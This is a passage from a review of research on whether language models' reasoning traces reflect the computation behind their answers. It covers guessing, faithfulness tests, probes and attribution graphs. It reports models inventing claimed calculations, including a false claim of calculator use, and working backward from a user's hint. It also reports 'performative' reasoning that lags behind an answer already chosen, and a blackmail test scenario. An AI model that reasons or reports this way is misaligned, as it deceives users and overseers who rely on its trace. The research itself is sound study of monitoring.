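Results from a task in which models tracked objects through a series of swaps support this explanation. Each swap is a separate line that a model can reread, and reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, typically by a factor of 4.6. Reasoning typically raised the same models' counting limits by only 7%.

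The researchers also trained probes on six open-weight models to estimate the count from the internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Within the models' limits, the probes for early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Beyond those limits, their estimates still rose with the true count, but only about a third to a half as steeply in five models and very slightly in the sixth. At the last layer, the estimates fell as the true count rose.

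Beyond the limit, the probes could not read the exact count from any layer, so these models had only an estimate of the total. An answer based on that estimate would look like a guess in a trace, even though it would be better than a blind guess. However, the probes do not show what happens to the estimate while a model reasons.

In a further experiment, a model used its written work in place of what it held internally. The researchers overwrote some of Gemma 4 26B's activations from one series of swaps with those from another. When the model answered immediately, its answers often moved towards the other series. When it reasoned first, it reread the swaps in its trace and recovered from the change in 38 of 39 cases.

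Writing out the steps should help with matrix elimination, because each entry has its own row and column, and a partly reduced matrix contains everything the solver needs to continue. The counting limit is therefore not a good explanation for why DeepSeek-R1 calculates less on large matrices. It does suggest a test, though. Researchers could give the model a partly reduced matrix with clearly numbered rows and see whether it continues the elimination.

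### Skipping the hardest step

The closest parallel to Sun and colleagues' account is *SoS1*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They asked models whether a polynomial could be written as a sum of squares, which would prove that it is never negative. For example, x⁴ + y⁴ − 2x²y² equals (x² − y²)².

Their fullest instructions set out five steps, and the early ones are mostly quick checks, such as whether the highest power is even. In the last step, the model has to express the polynomial using a matrix and check that the matrix can never produce a negative value, which may take a long calculation. Models often skipped this step and guessed the answer from the earlier ones, particularly when the polynomial was long and complex. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, also tended to skip it on simpler problems. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, took longer and worked through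 all the steps.

We would expect this if models avoid tedious calculation as problems get harder. But Li, Zhu and colleagues do not report how many guesses they found or how they distinguished a guess from a legitimate shortcut. For example, if the highest power is odd, the polynomial cannot be a sum of squares and the later steps are unnecessary. Skipping the last step is a guess only if the earlier checks have not settled the answer. The question also has only two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time.

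The models struggled partly because they lacked a good method. On average, 57% of valid answers were correct with the plain question and 75% with the full instructions. DeepSeek-R1 reached 81%, but gave a valid answer to only 234 of the 340 problems. The researchers link the missing answers to long inputs and timeouts, so on many problems R1's difficulty may have been finishing.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked mathematicians to review o3-mini's traces on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. According to *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, the mathematicians found that the model relied on intuition and that its reasoning lacked rigour. This judgement about style does not show that the model was guessing, because an argument can lack rigour and still contain a good deal of calculation, and a mathematician's hunch can rest on years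 of relevant knowledge.

Unlike models that are reluctant to calculate, Grok 4 seems to favour calculation. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a review that Grok's developer xAI paid for, describes it as good at involved computations and inclined to favour "low-level grinds".

Models have improved a lot on FrontierMath since the o3-mini review. At its high effort setting, o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that this later model scored 29% on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers and 10% on the fourth, the hardest. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth tier.

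These scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The scores also do not show whether newer models guess less, because the benchmark grades only the final answer. But models can run Python code during the test, so they have less reason to guess the result of a long calculation.

### Mistakes in the calculation and in the plan

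DeepSeek-R1 looks quite different in a study of simulated code execution. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave short Python programs to DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an OpenAI model that they call both o4-mini and GPT-4o. They asked the models what each program would output. Three of the researchers independently labelled the failing traces, three more reviewed the labels, and the team sorted the failures into nine types.

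The counts in their table add up to 1,400 failures on valid inputs. Of these, 670 (48%) were computation errors, such as mistakes in arithmetic, in converting numbers and in counting the items in a list. In one case, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, and the error carried through to later results. For DeepSeek-R1, 224 of 418 failures (54%) were computation errors.

The failure types closest to guessing are skipped statements, in which the model leaves out part of the program, and hallucinations, in which it makes up a result. Together they account for 147 failures, or 10.5%. In another 99 traces, the model's reasoning was plausible but it had not checked it properly. Adding these would raise the share to 18%. One hallucination closely resembles the behaviour that Sun and colleagues suspect. Claude calculated a series of values correctly up to a certain point, then made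 up the large numbers that came next.

The mix of errors also changed with difficulty, but in the opposite direction to OMEGA's. The researchers tested the models on typical inputs and on edge cases, such as empty lists and very large numbers, and the models failed nearly twice as often on the edge cases. Computation errors rose from 39% of failures on typical inputs to 53% on edge cases, while skipped statements and hallucinations fell from 13% to 9%. This shows that failures on harder problems need not involve more guessing, though it is not a general result about difficulty, because extreme numbers make arithmetic harder.

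Two differences from OMEGA limit the comparison. These models got 85% to 98% of the outputs right, so their failures were mostly lapses on a task they could usually do, whereas DeepSeek-R1 failed most of OMEGA's hardest problems. Each failing trace also received only one error type, so a trace labeled "computation error" for an arithmetic slip could also contain a later guess that the label didn't record.

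A trace can also fail without a slip or a guess. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) used a rule-based program to classify 1,068 wrong answers to school word problems. In 254 of them (24%), the model carried out a wrong plan with correct arithmetic. In another 253, it misread the question and solved a different problem. Only 136 (13%) were computation errors.

One of Hegde's examples involves ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and doubled that to reach $82. The right answer is $18, because the model should not have multiplied the eggs by 3. Every calculation is still correct, so a check like Sun and colleagues' would give this trace a per-step accuracy of 100%. The answer also follows from the work, so it is not a guess.

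About two-thirds of the failures contained no false equation. If wrong plans were also common in OMEGA's failing traces, they would help explain how traces with accurate computation steps could end in wrong answers. Wrong plans are probably less common in matrix rank problems, where the standard method is well known, but a model could still carry out a useless series of row operations correctly.

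Three other types of failure in Hegde's list are closer to guessing. In 114 cases the model never worked out a quantity it needed, in 94 it set up an equation without solving it, and in 73 it did not engage with the question. Together these make up 26% of the failures. These proportions may not apply to reasoning models, because the model tested, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, dates from 2023, is not a reasoning model, and solved only 28% of the test questions at the first attempt.

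Hegde also tested whether the method written in a trace predicted the model's answer to a changed question. For each of 847 questions, Hegde turned the trace into a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's output with the model's new answer. The two matched for 146 of 268 correct traces (54%) but only 95 of 579 wrong ones (16%). For example, when the price of an egg rose from $2 to $5, the method in the duck trace gave $205, but the model answered $450.

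So the model rarely repeated the method it had written in a wrong trace. This might mean the trace did not describe a settled method. But the model got only 29% of the changed questions right, so it may often have tried to use the same method and made a new mistake.

### Does the diagnosis help to repair the answer?

If a label correctly identifies why a trace failed, a repair aimed at that cause should work better than trying again. Abdollahi and colleagues tried this on 439 of the computation errors. They did the failed calculation in Python, gave the model the correct part of its trace and the right result, and asked it to continue. This fixed 258 of the answers (about 59%). For DeepSeek-R1, it fixed 98 of 155.

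These results suggest that arithmetic was the problem in many of the traces, although the researchers do not report how often a second attempt succeeded without being given the right result. In the remaining failures, the models sometimes ignored the result, made a new mistake or got the program's logic wrong.

By comparison, Yang and colleagues' repairs rarely led to a right answer on competition problems their model had always failed. Repairs therefore seem to help more when the model can solve the rest of the problem.

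Hegde's diagnoses were less useful. On the 1,068 failures, second attempts were correct 18.5% of the time when guided by the diagnosis and 15.1% without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The method did worse on new questions, where a classifier had to predict the type of failure and was right only 59% of the time. Hegde's system flagged 540 answers as probably wrong and had the model try those questions again. The second attempts corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but replaced 50 of the 67 right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of eight questions out of 1,319. The best version of the system gained 15, which is too few to rule out chance.

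A label such as "wrong plan" identifies the type of mistake but doesn't supply a better plan. In the code study, the model received corrected calculations that it could use directly. For matrix rank, it could likewise use the correct value of a particular entry, whereas "too much conjecture" would be a vague label like "wrong plan".

### Comparing the studies

The table lists these results alongside Sun and colleagues' finding that conjecture took up more of the text as matrices grew. The percentages are shares of failing traces, and each study defines guessing differently. For counting, the low end of the range is the 239 traces left after removing the last group, and the high end is all 434 traces without visible support.

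| Task | Model | Labeller | Share of guess-like failures | Was difficulty varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix rank | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, one step at a time | Not counted | Yes, by matrix size |
| Counting identical items | Many reasoning models, in 117 tests | Researchers with help from a language model | 34% to 62% | Yes, by length, but with one total for all lengths |
| Sums of squares | Several, including o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview | Not stated | Not counted | Yes, with guesses more common on long, complex polynomials |
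| Simulated code execution | DeepSeek-R1 and three others | Six researchers | 10.5%, or 18% with unchecked reasoning | Partly, with typical inputs and edge cases |
| School word problems | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | A program with fixed rules | 26% | No |

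## Do the written steps determine the answer?

While working on a competition geometry problem, a model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Much later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Sun and colleagues' prompt would probably label both steps as conjecture. But according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

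A label describes only what a step looks like, so to learn whether the step affects the answer, researchers have to alter the trace, or have the model write part of it again, and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests that later studies build on: cutting the trace short and asking for an answer at once, and inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on easy science questions.

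### Continuing from part of a trace

Because models choose tokens partly at random, a model can continue the same unfinished trace in many different ways. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, use this to measure how much progress a trace has made. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there:

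potential = P(correct final answer | question and trace so far)

The researchers estimate the model's chance of answering correctly from a given point in its reasoning by having it continue from that point 128 times and taking the share of continuations that end in the correct answer. The standard error of this estimate is at most 4.4 percentage points.

Suppose a model attempts the same determinant problem twice and gets it right both times. In one trace it works out the answer, while in the other it makes no progress and then writes a number that happens to be correct. The table gives invented results for both traces.

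| Part of the trace kept | Derived answer: correct continuations out of 128 | Guessed answer: correct continuations out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (6%) | 8 (6%) |
| First 25% | 13 (10%) | 5 (4%) |
| First 50% | 58 (45%) | 3 (2%) |
| First 75% | 90 (70%) | 4 (3%) |
| First 95% | 124 (97%) | 3 (2%) |
| All | 128 (100%) | 128 (100%) |

Both curves start at 6% because the model has written nothing yet. In the second quarter of the derived trace, the model got past a step it usually fails, such as an awkward row subtraction. In the guessed trace, the chance of a correct answer never rose. With 95% of that trace written, the model was still wrong 125 times out of 128, so the earlier text did little to support the answer.

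Bachmann and colleagues call this pattern a late spike. They divide each trace into 20 pieces and count a late spike if the potential is still below 5% at the second-to-last point. They tested correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition questions, leaving out questions that a model always got right. Late spikes made up 20% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% from Qwen2.5-7B, 10% from Qwen3-0.6B and 0% from Qwen3-32B. Of these four, only the Qwen3 models are reasoning models. Two Llama models without reasoning training had rates of 5% and 6%, so a lack of that training does not by itself lead to a high rate.

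In one of these traces, Qwen3-0.6B followed an unproductive approach for a long time and then answered 80. The number was correct but had no connection to the work, and the model's output stated this.

A late spike can come from a sound calculation as well as a guess, because the potential also stays low until the end if the model usually gets the last step wrong. Bachmann and colleagues found that models could struggle with surprisingly easy steps. In a problem about a walk with a coffee stop, a small Qwen2.5 model's potential barely rose when it set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed. The large rise came when it put the speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop. The researchers linked late spikes to guessing by reading examples, so the percentages are estimates of how often models guess correctly, not direct counts.

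The right threshold also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, the researchers raised it from 5% to 25% and found late spikes in 18% to 19% of correct answers. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition questions, the rate was below 2% for every model. For the rank of a nine-row matrix, a model that guessed blindly would have a potential of about 11% throughout, so the 5% threshold would miss all of its lucky guesses.

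Lucky guesses matter most for the pass@k score, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. If a model cannot solve a problem but guesses correctly 1% of the time, it has a 72% chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts. When Bachmann and colleagues removed answers with late spikes from the AIME 2025 results of the two Qwen2.5 models, the models' pass@k scores fell considerably. Sun and colleagues used a score of this kind, with 32 attempts, on the letter-distribution problems. The same score would be almost meaningless on nine-row rank problems, since 32 blind guesses would include the right rank about 98% of the time.

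The same study also has good evidence that models use the written steps. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginning of a trace by the much larger Qwen3-32B and let it continue. With as little as 20% of the larger model's trace, the small model solved AIME 2025 problems it could not solve alone. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a different company's model, also helped, even though they read quite differently. The small model could not already have had these ideas, so it must have taken them from the text.

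### What would a wrong guess look like?

The late-spike statistic covers only correct answers. It cannot be applied directly to Sun and colleagues' traces, because a failing trace ends with zero potential however the model reached its answer. If the model never solves the problem, as may happen at OMEGA's highest levels, the potential is zero throughout.

Another measure is the share of continuations that reach the same answer as the original trace, even if that answer is wrong. Bachmann and colleagues call this share the trace's stability. They found that stability was not always higher for correct answers, and that a model can settle on a wrong answer very early.

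*Legibility is Not Interpretability* applies the same measure, with 50 continuations per step, to Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the probability of the eventual wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of failing traces. In 24% it climbed suddenly, with a single step accounting for at least half of the rise, and in 12.4% it was high from the first step. Qwen3 models with reasoning off reached their wrong answers suddenly about half the time. The step that most often made a large difference in failing traces was the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up its answer at the end.

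Most of the reasoning model's wrong answers, then, were not made up at the last minute. But a gradual climb can also occur when a model reasons its way into accepting a guess, without calculating the answer. To save computing time, the researchers also left out traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. These may well include the reasoning spirals that Sun and colleagues describe.

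A sudden rise at the end also has two possible causes. The model may have guessed, or it may have calculated correctly and slipped in the last operation. Potential and stability together can often distinguish the two. Suppose a nine-row matrix has rank 8, and three failing traces all end in 9. The model continues each trace from a point just before the end, with these invented results:

| What went wrong | Continuations ending in 8 (correct) | Continuations ending in 9 | Other answers |
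|---|---|---|---|
| An early slip carried through the elimination | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| A slip in the last operation | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A guess | 15% | 20% | 65% |

In the first trace, the faulty matrix leads almost every continuation to 9. In the second, the model nearly always avoids the slip on another try. In the third, the answers are scattered because the text doesn't point to any of them.

Guessing would be harder to detect if the model guessed the same way every time. If it always assumes that a large matrix has full rank, nearly all continuations will end in 9, as they do after an early slip. Someone would then have to read the trace to see whether it contains an elimination that leads to 9.

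### Changing the numbers in a step

Resampling measures whether a step makes an answer more likely. Another approach is to change what the step says and see whether that affects the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the numbers in a sentence by 1, 2 or 3, or deleting the sentence if it has no numbers. It then makes the model answer immediately and measures the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace.

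They test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The first test asks whether the model needs the step when it has all the earlier work. The second asks whether the step can lead the model to its answer when the earlier work is unreliable. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|*a* − *b*| + |*c* − *d*|)

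Here, when the earlier steps are intact, *a* is the probability with the step intact and *b* is the probability with it altered; *c* and *d* are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. For example, altering a row subtraction might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are altered. The score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The first test alone would show only the 0.02 drop, which would make the step look almost useless.

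Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. In the May 2026 version of the paper, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH benchmark were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

The paper also reports that only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7 in AIME traces from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A step can score well below 0.7 and still affect the answer, so this figure does not show that the other 97.7% were decorative.

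Most of the decorative steps were calculations. In one example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x*, then worked through it again to check the result. Changing the numbers in the check altered the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. Sun and colleagues' labeller would count this check as computation, although the answer would have been the same without it. So in a trace that is 65% computation, only a small part of that arithmetic may affect the answer.

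Many steps don't affect the answer because they come after the model has settled on it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cut steps from the end of correct traces and made the model answer. It tested four reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, and in every pairing an average of more than 60% of the steps could be cut without losing the right answer. This share fell as MATH-500 problems got harder, and on the hardest ones it averaged between 46% and 85%, depending on the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that nearly all traces on AIME problems contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while fewer did on easier benchmarks. The written steps therefore seem to matter more on hard problems, at least until the problems are so hard that the model never solves them.

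Zhao and colleagues tested their score by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asking the model to answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the model's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The score therefore seems to identify text the model can do without. But they do not report separate scores for failing traces, which may contain fewer repeated checks of a settled answer and more steps that lead the model toward a wrong one.

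### Making the model use a step or ignore it

Zhao and colleagues also tried to control whether a model uses a step without changing the step's wording. They averaged the model's internal activations over steps with scores of at least 0.9, did the same for steps with a score of zero, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations for a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should make the model rely on that step less.

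They tested the first effect on problems where the model still answered correctly after they had put false numbers into a step. If the model began to use that step, its answer should become wrong. They tested the second effect on problems where the false numbers had misled the model, so ignoring the step should restore the right answer.

With the 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, the first intervention turned 49.8% of right answers on MATH problems into wrong ones. A random change of the same size did so only 2% of the time, so the effect was not just general damage to the model. The second intervention corrected 69.2% of wrong answers, compared with 30.2% for a random change. The effects were much weaker in a model based on Llama, at 14.0% against 5.0% for the first intervention and 54.2% against 47.9% for the second. All these figures are for the layer of each model that worked best.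 Those for the first intervention also count any wrong answer as a success, even one that the false numbers did not imply.

In the Qwen-based model, at least, the same sentence in the same place may or may not affect the answer. In another test, the researchers collected cases in which a model wrote a correct check of its work but still gave a wrong answer. Making the model rely more on the check corrected up to 51% of these answers, so a failing trace can contain the calculation that would have prevented the failure.

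### Do plans matter more than calculations?

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to compare the types of sentence in their scheme. They chose ten competition problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace from each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They used only those continuations in the second group in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. They counted a sentence as important if the two groups led to different final answers.

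Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on earlier work were more important than sentences that calculated. A second model showed the same pattern. When the researchers instead cut the trace after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, calculations ranked as most important.

One problem that illustrates the difference asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was heading for 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of answering correctly jumped. It then calculated that the number was 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. If the researchers had made it answer just after the thirteenth sentence, it would have been wrong, because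 it had not yet done the conversion. By that test, the later arithmetic is the step that matters, while by resampling it is the decision to convert.

Both ways of assigning credit are reasonable, because the decision determined whether the model would find the answer and the calculation produced it. For matrix rank, a sentence such as "let's reduce the matrix instead" could lead to all 36 row subtractions of a nine-row elimination. That sentence would take only a few tokens, and Sun and colleagues' prompt might label it as conjecture. So the conjecture share can include some of the most important steps in a trace, and we cannot tell from a fall in computation's share whether the model made a bad decision or failed to carry out a good one.

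Calculations can also strongly affect the answer when the model is unreliable at them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps that most often made a large difference in the reasoning model's correct traces. This model had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for the one that Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied, so it may have made more arithmetic errors. The measures also differed. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the effect of each type of sentence, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* counted how often a step shifted the likely answer by more than 10 percentage points.

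It is hard to pick out the decisive steps by reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that even the best of several language models did poorly when asked to rate the importance of each step. Models trained for the task did better, but mostly on failing traces. Of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were decisive in failing traces, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. The text of a failing trace therefore holds some clues to where it went wrong. Part of this success may be trivial, though, because the decisive step in a failing trace is often the final answer, which is easy to recognise.

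### Necessary steps that seem to do nothing

A model may need every row subtraction to find a matrix's rank, even if none of them noticeably raises its potential. If the model always eliminates three-row matrices correctly, its potential is close to 100% before it writes anything and stays there. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but cannot skip.

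A flat, high curve therefore shows only that the model would reliably solve the problem, perhaps by doing a calculation it had yet to write. With reasoning on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces had a high chance of success from the first step, compared with 24% with reasoning off. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", but the curves don't show that the model had already worked out the answers.

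Tests that alter one step at a time have a similar weakness when a trace contains two routes to the same answer. For the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 1), a model might rule out rank 3 twice, once because the second row is double the first and once because the determinant is zero. If researchers altered one of these steps, the model could rely on the other, so each would look decorative even if the model had used both. Altering the earlier steps as well, as Zhao and colleagues do, partly solves this problem, as does deleting many steps at once.

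In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from models' solutions and counted how often the answer changed. In an extreme case, Kimi-K2.5's answers to school word problems changed only 1.4% of the time. The model got 96% of the problems right when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly. It therefore needed to write something to solve most of the problems, even though removing any one sentence rarely changed its answer.

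For two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, removing a sentence changed the answer 91% to 93% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign of genuine reasoning. The result is hard to reconcile with the low scores that Zhao and colleagues found for a smaller model trained in the same way, even allowing for the different problems. It also seems too high, since solutions usually include some restatement, which could be removed without affecting the answer. Some answers may have changed because the gap in the text disrupted the model's output, regardless of what the missing sentence contained.

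That possibility affects every test that edits a trace, because the model has to continue from text it would not have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences written by the researchers with sentences the model produced when it tried again from the same point. In a scenario where models could choose to blackmail someone, the researchers' sentences had little effect on the final decision, while the models' own sentences sometimes eliminated blackmail. Deleting a sentence can also fail as a test, because the model often writes the same idea again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and found that some sentences that had seemed unimportant had large effects.

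The problem may be smaller in mathematics. On competition problems, the model ignored 9% of the inserted sentences that the researchers wrote and 32% of those it wrote itself. In the blackmail scenario, it ignored 25% and 11%, respectively. A false number in an elimination may be harder to ignore than a doubt about blackmail, because the next row operation has to use that number.

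## What do the model's internal states show?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, once wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, although it had no calculator. A labeller would probably still have called the step computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity that produced the number.

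### Real and claimed calculation

A language model passes each token through many layers, which turn it into long lists of numbers called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to be used for several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that roughly reproduces the original's activity from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly they affected each other and the next token. The researchers remove minor connections and group similar features until they can follow the main steps from prompt to answer.

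For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one active route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went more directly from Dallas to Austin. The model was therefore both working out the answer and using a shortcut. Because a graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

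They used the same method on three pieces of written reasoning:

- **A square root.** The model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it finding the square root of 64, and it still got 8 when the researchers changed the answer that the user had suggested.
- **A cosine with no hint.** The model claimed to have used a calculator for the cosine of 23,423. The graph showed no sign of a calculation.
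- **The same cosine with a hint.** The user said that the final answer was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. When the researchers changed the hint, the model's working changed to reach the new answer.

The second case looks like a pure guess, but the graph could have missed some of the model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model might favour certain digits because cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0. Its answer would then be an informed guess, like the rough totals that Dai and Fan read from models that had lost count.

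In the third case, the model did calculate, but in the opposite direction from the one it wrote down. A model that had already decided that a matrix has full rank could also work backward, by writing a subtraction that leaves the last row non-zero. Sun and colleagues' arithmetic check should catch many invented results, such as 0.8, which is not the cosine. The higher per-step accuracy they found on larger matrices therefore suggests that invented results made up little of the computation there.

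These three prompts were all given to one model, which was not a reasoning model. Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts where they already had a good idea of what they would find, and they say that their graphs give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs also don't explain why the model used the hint, because the method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which control what it draws on from earlier tokens. The cases show that a model can write down a calculation it did not do, but not how often this happens.

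### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Measuring how often a model's text lags behind its answer requires a method that works on many traces. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its trace in three ways:

- A probe made the prediction from the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the trace short and took the option the model then thought most likely.
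- A reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text. Its instructions were not to solve the question, and to make no prediction unless the text leaned towards an answer.

If the probe can predict the answer well before the reader can, the model already has a preferred answer that its text doesn't yet show. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In one example, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". Before the trace began, the probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

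In another example, R1's reasoning was leading to an answer about the programming language Python that is right for version 2. R1 then wrote that the question was about version 3, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

The researchers tested R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. They measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over a trace and took the difference. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 75% to 95% over a whole trace and the reader's rose from 35% to 95%, the probe would gain 20 percentage points and the reader 60, so the gap would be 0.40.

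| Model | Questions | Gap between probe and reader | Gap between forced answering and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap almost disappears on the harder questions for R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS, so the contrast between easy and hard questions depends a good deal on the model.

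The gap compares how fast the methods improve, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would have a gap of zero. A gap near zero therefore does not mean that the text reveals everything. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering were still somewhat ahead of the reader.

A weak probe could also make the gap look small by missing an answer the model had already reached. The researchers trained their probes on MMLU-Redux and used them on GPQA-Diamond without retraining. Averaged over whole traces, the probe for R1 predicted the final answer 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed almost the same tiny gap for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, so a weak probe is probably not the explanation.

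Smaller models trained on R1's output provide further evidence that difficulty matters. The same MMLU-Redux questions are harder for these models, and their final answers were less predictable than R1's at the start of the trace.

### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark where a model backtracked, reconsidered earlier work or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces had 2.0 of these events per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For backtracking alone, the figures were 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, with 5.3 events per 100 steps in its high-confidence traces and 9.6 in the others.

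The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. By the paper's counts, they are about twice as common in less confident traces, but many also appear in confident ones.

A "wait" is some evidence that the model has been unsure, but weak evidence that it is changing its mind at that moment. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond it was not, and the results for GPT-OSS depended on the window length and the size of shift that the researchers counted.

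Sun and colleagues' labeller would probably count many of these steps as conjecture. Part of the rise in conjecture on larger matrices could therefore accurately reflect R1's uncertainty about the answer. R1 could still have been avoiding calculation, since a model can be uncertain of the rank because it has not done the elimination.

### Why harder problems seem to have opposite effects

Boppana and colleagues found that the text tracks the model's belief more closely on harder questions, while Sun and colleagues found more conjecture in the text on harder problems. Both can be true because the first finding concerns whether the text keeps up with the model's preferred answer, and the second concerns what the text contains. A model with no idea of the rank may write one conjecture after another, and a reader could correctly infer from this that it has no idea.

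However, we can't infer that R1's failing traces on large matrices are faithful. Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model can prefer an option before it has done any work. OMEGA's questions are open-ended, although matrix rank falls between the two formats because it has few plausible values.

Boppana and colleagues also included all traces, whether the answer was right or wrong, while Sun and colleagues labelled only failures. If R1's text lagged behind its preferred answer mainly when that answer was wrong, an average over all traces could hide the lag.

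The most important difference may be whether the model can solve the problem at all. R1 can work out many GPQA-Diamond questions, so it has a belief about the answer that its text can track, but its accuracy was close to zero at OMEGA's highest levels. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models that found GPQA-Diamond too hard. They left those results out because the models' answers had collapsed, presumably onto one or two options, which would distort the predictions.

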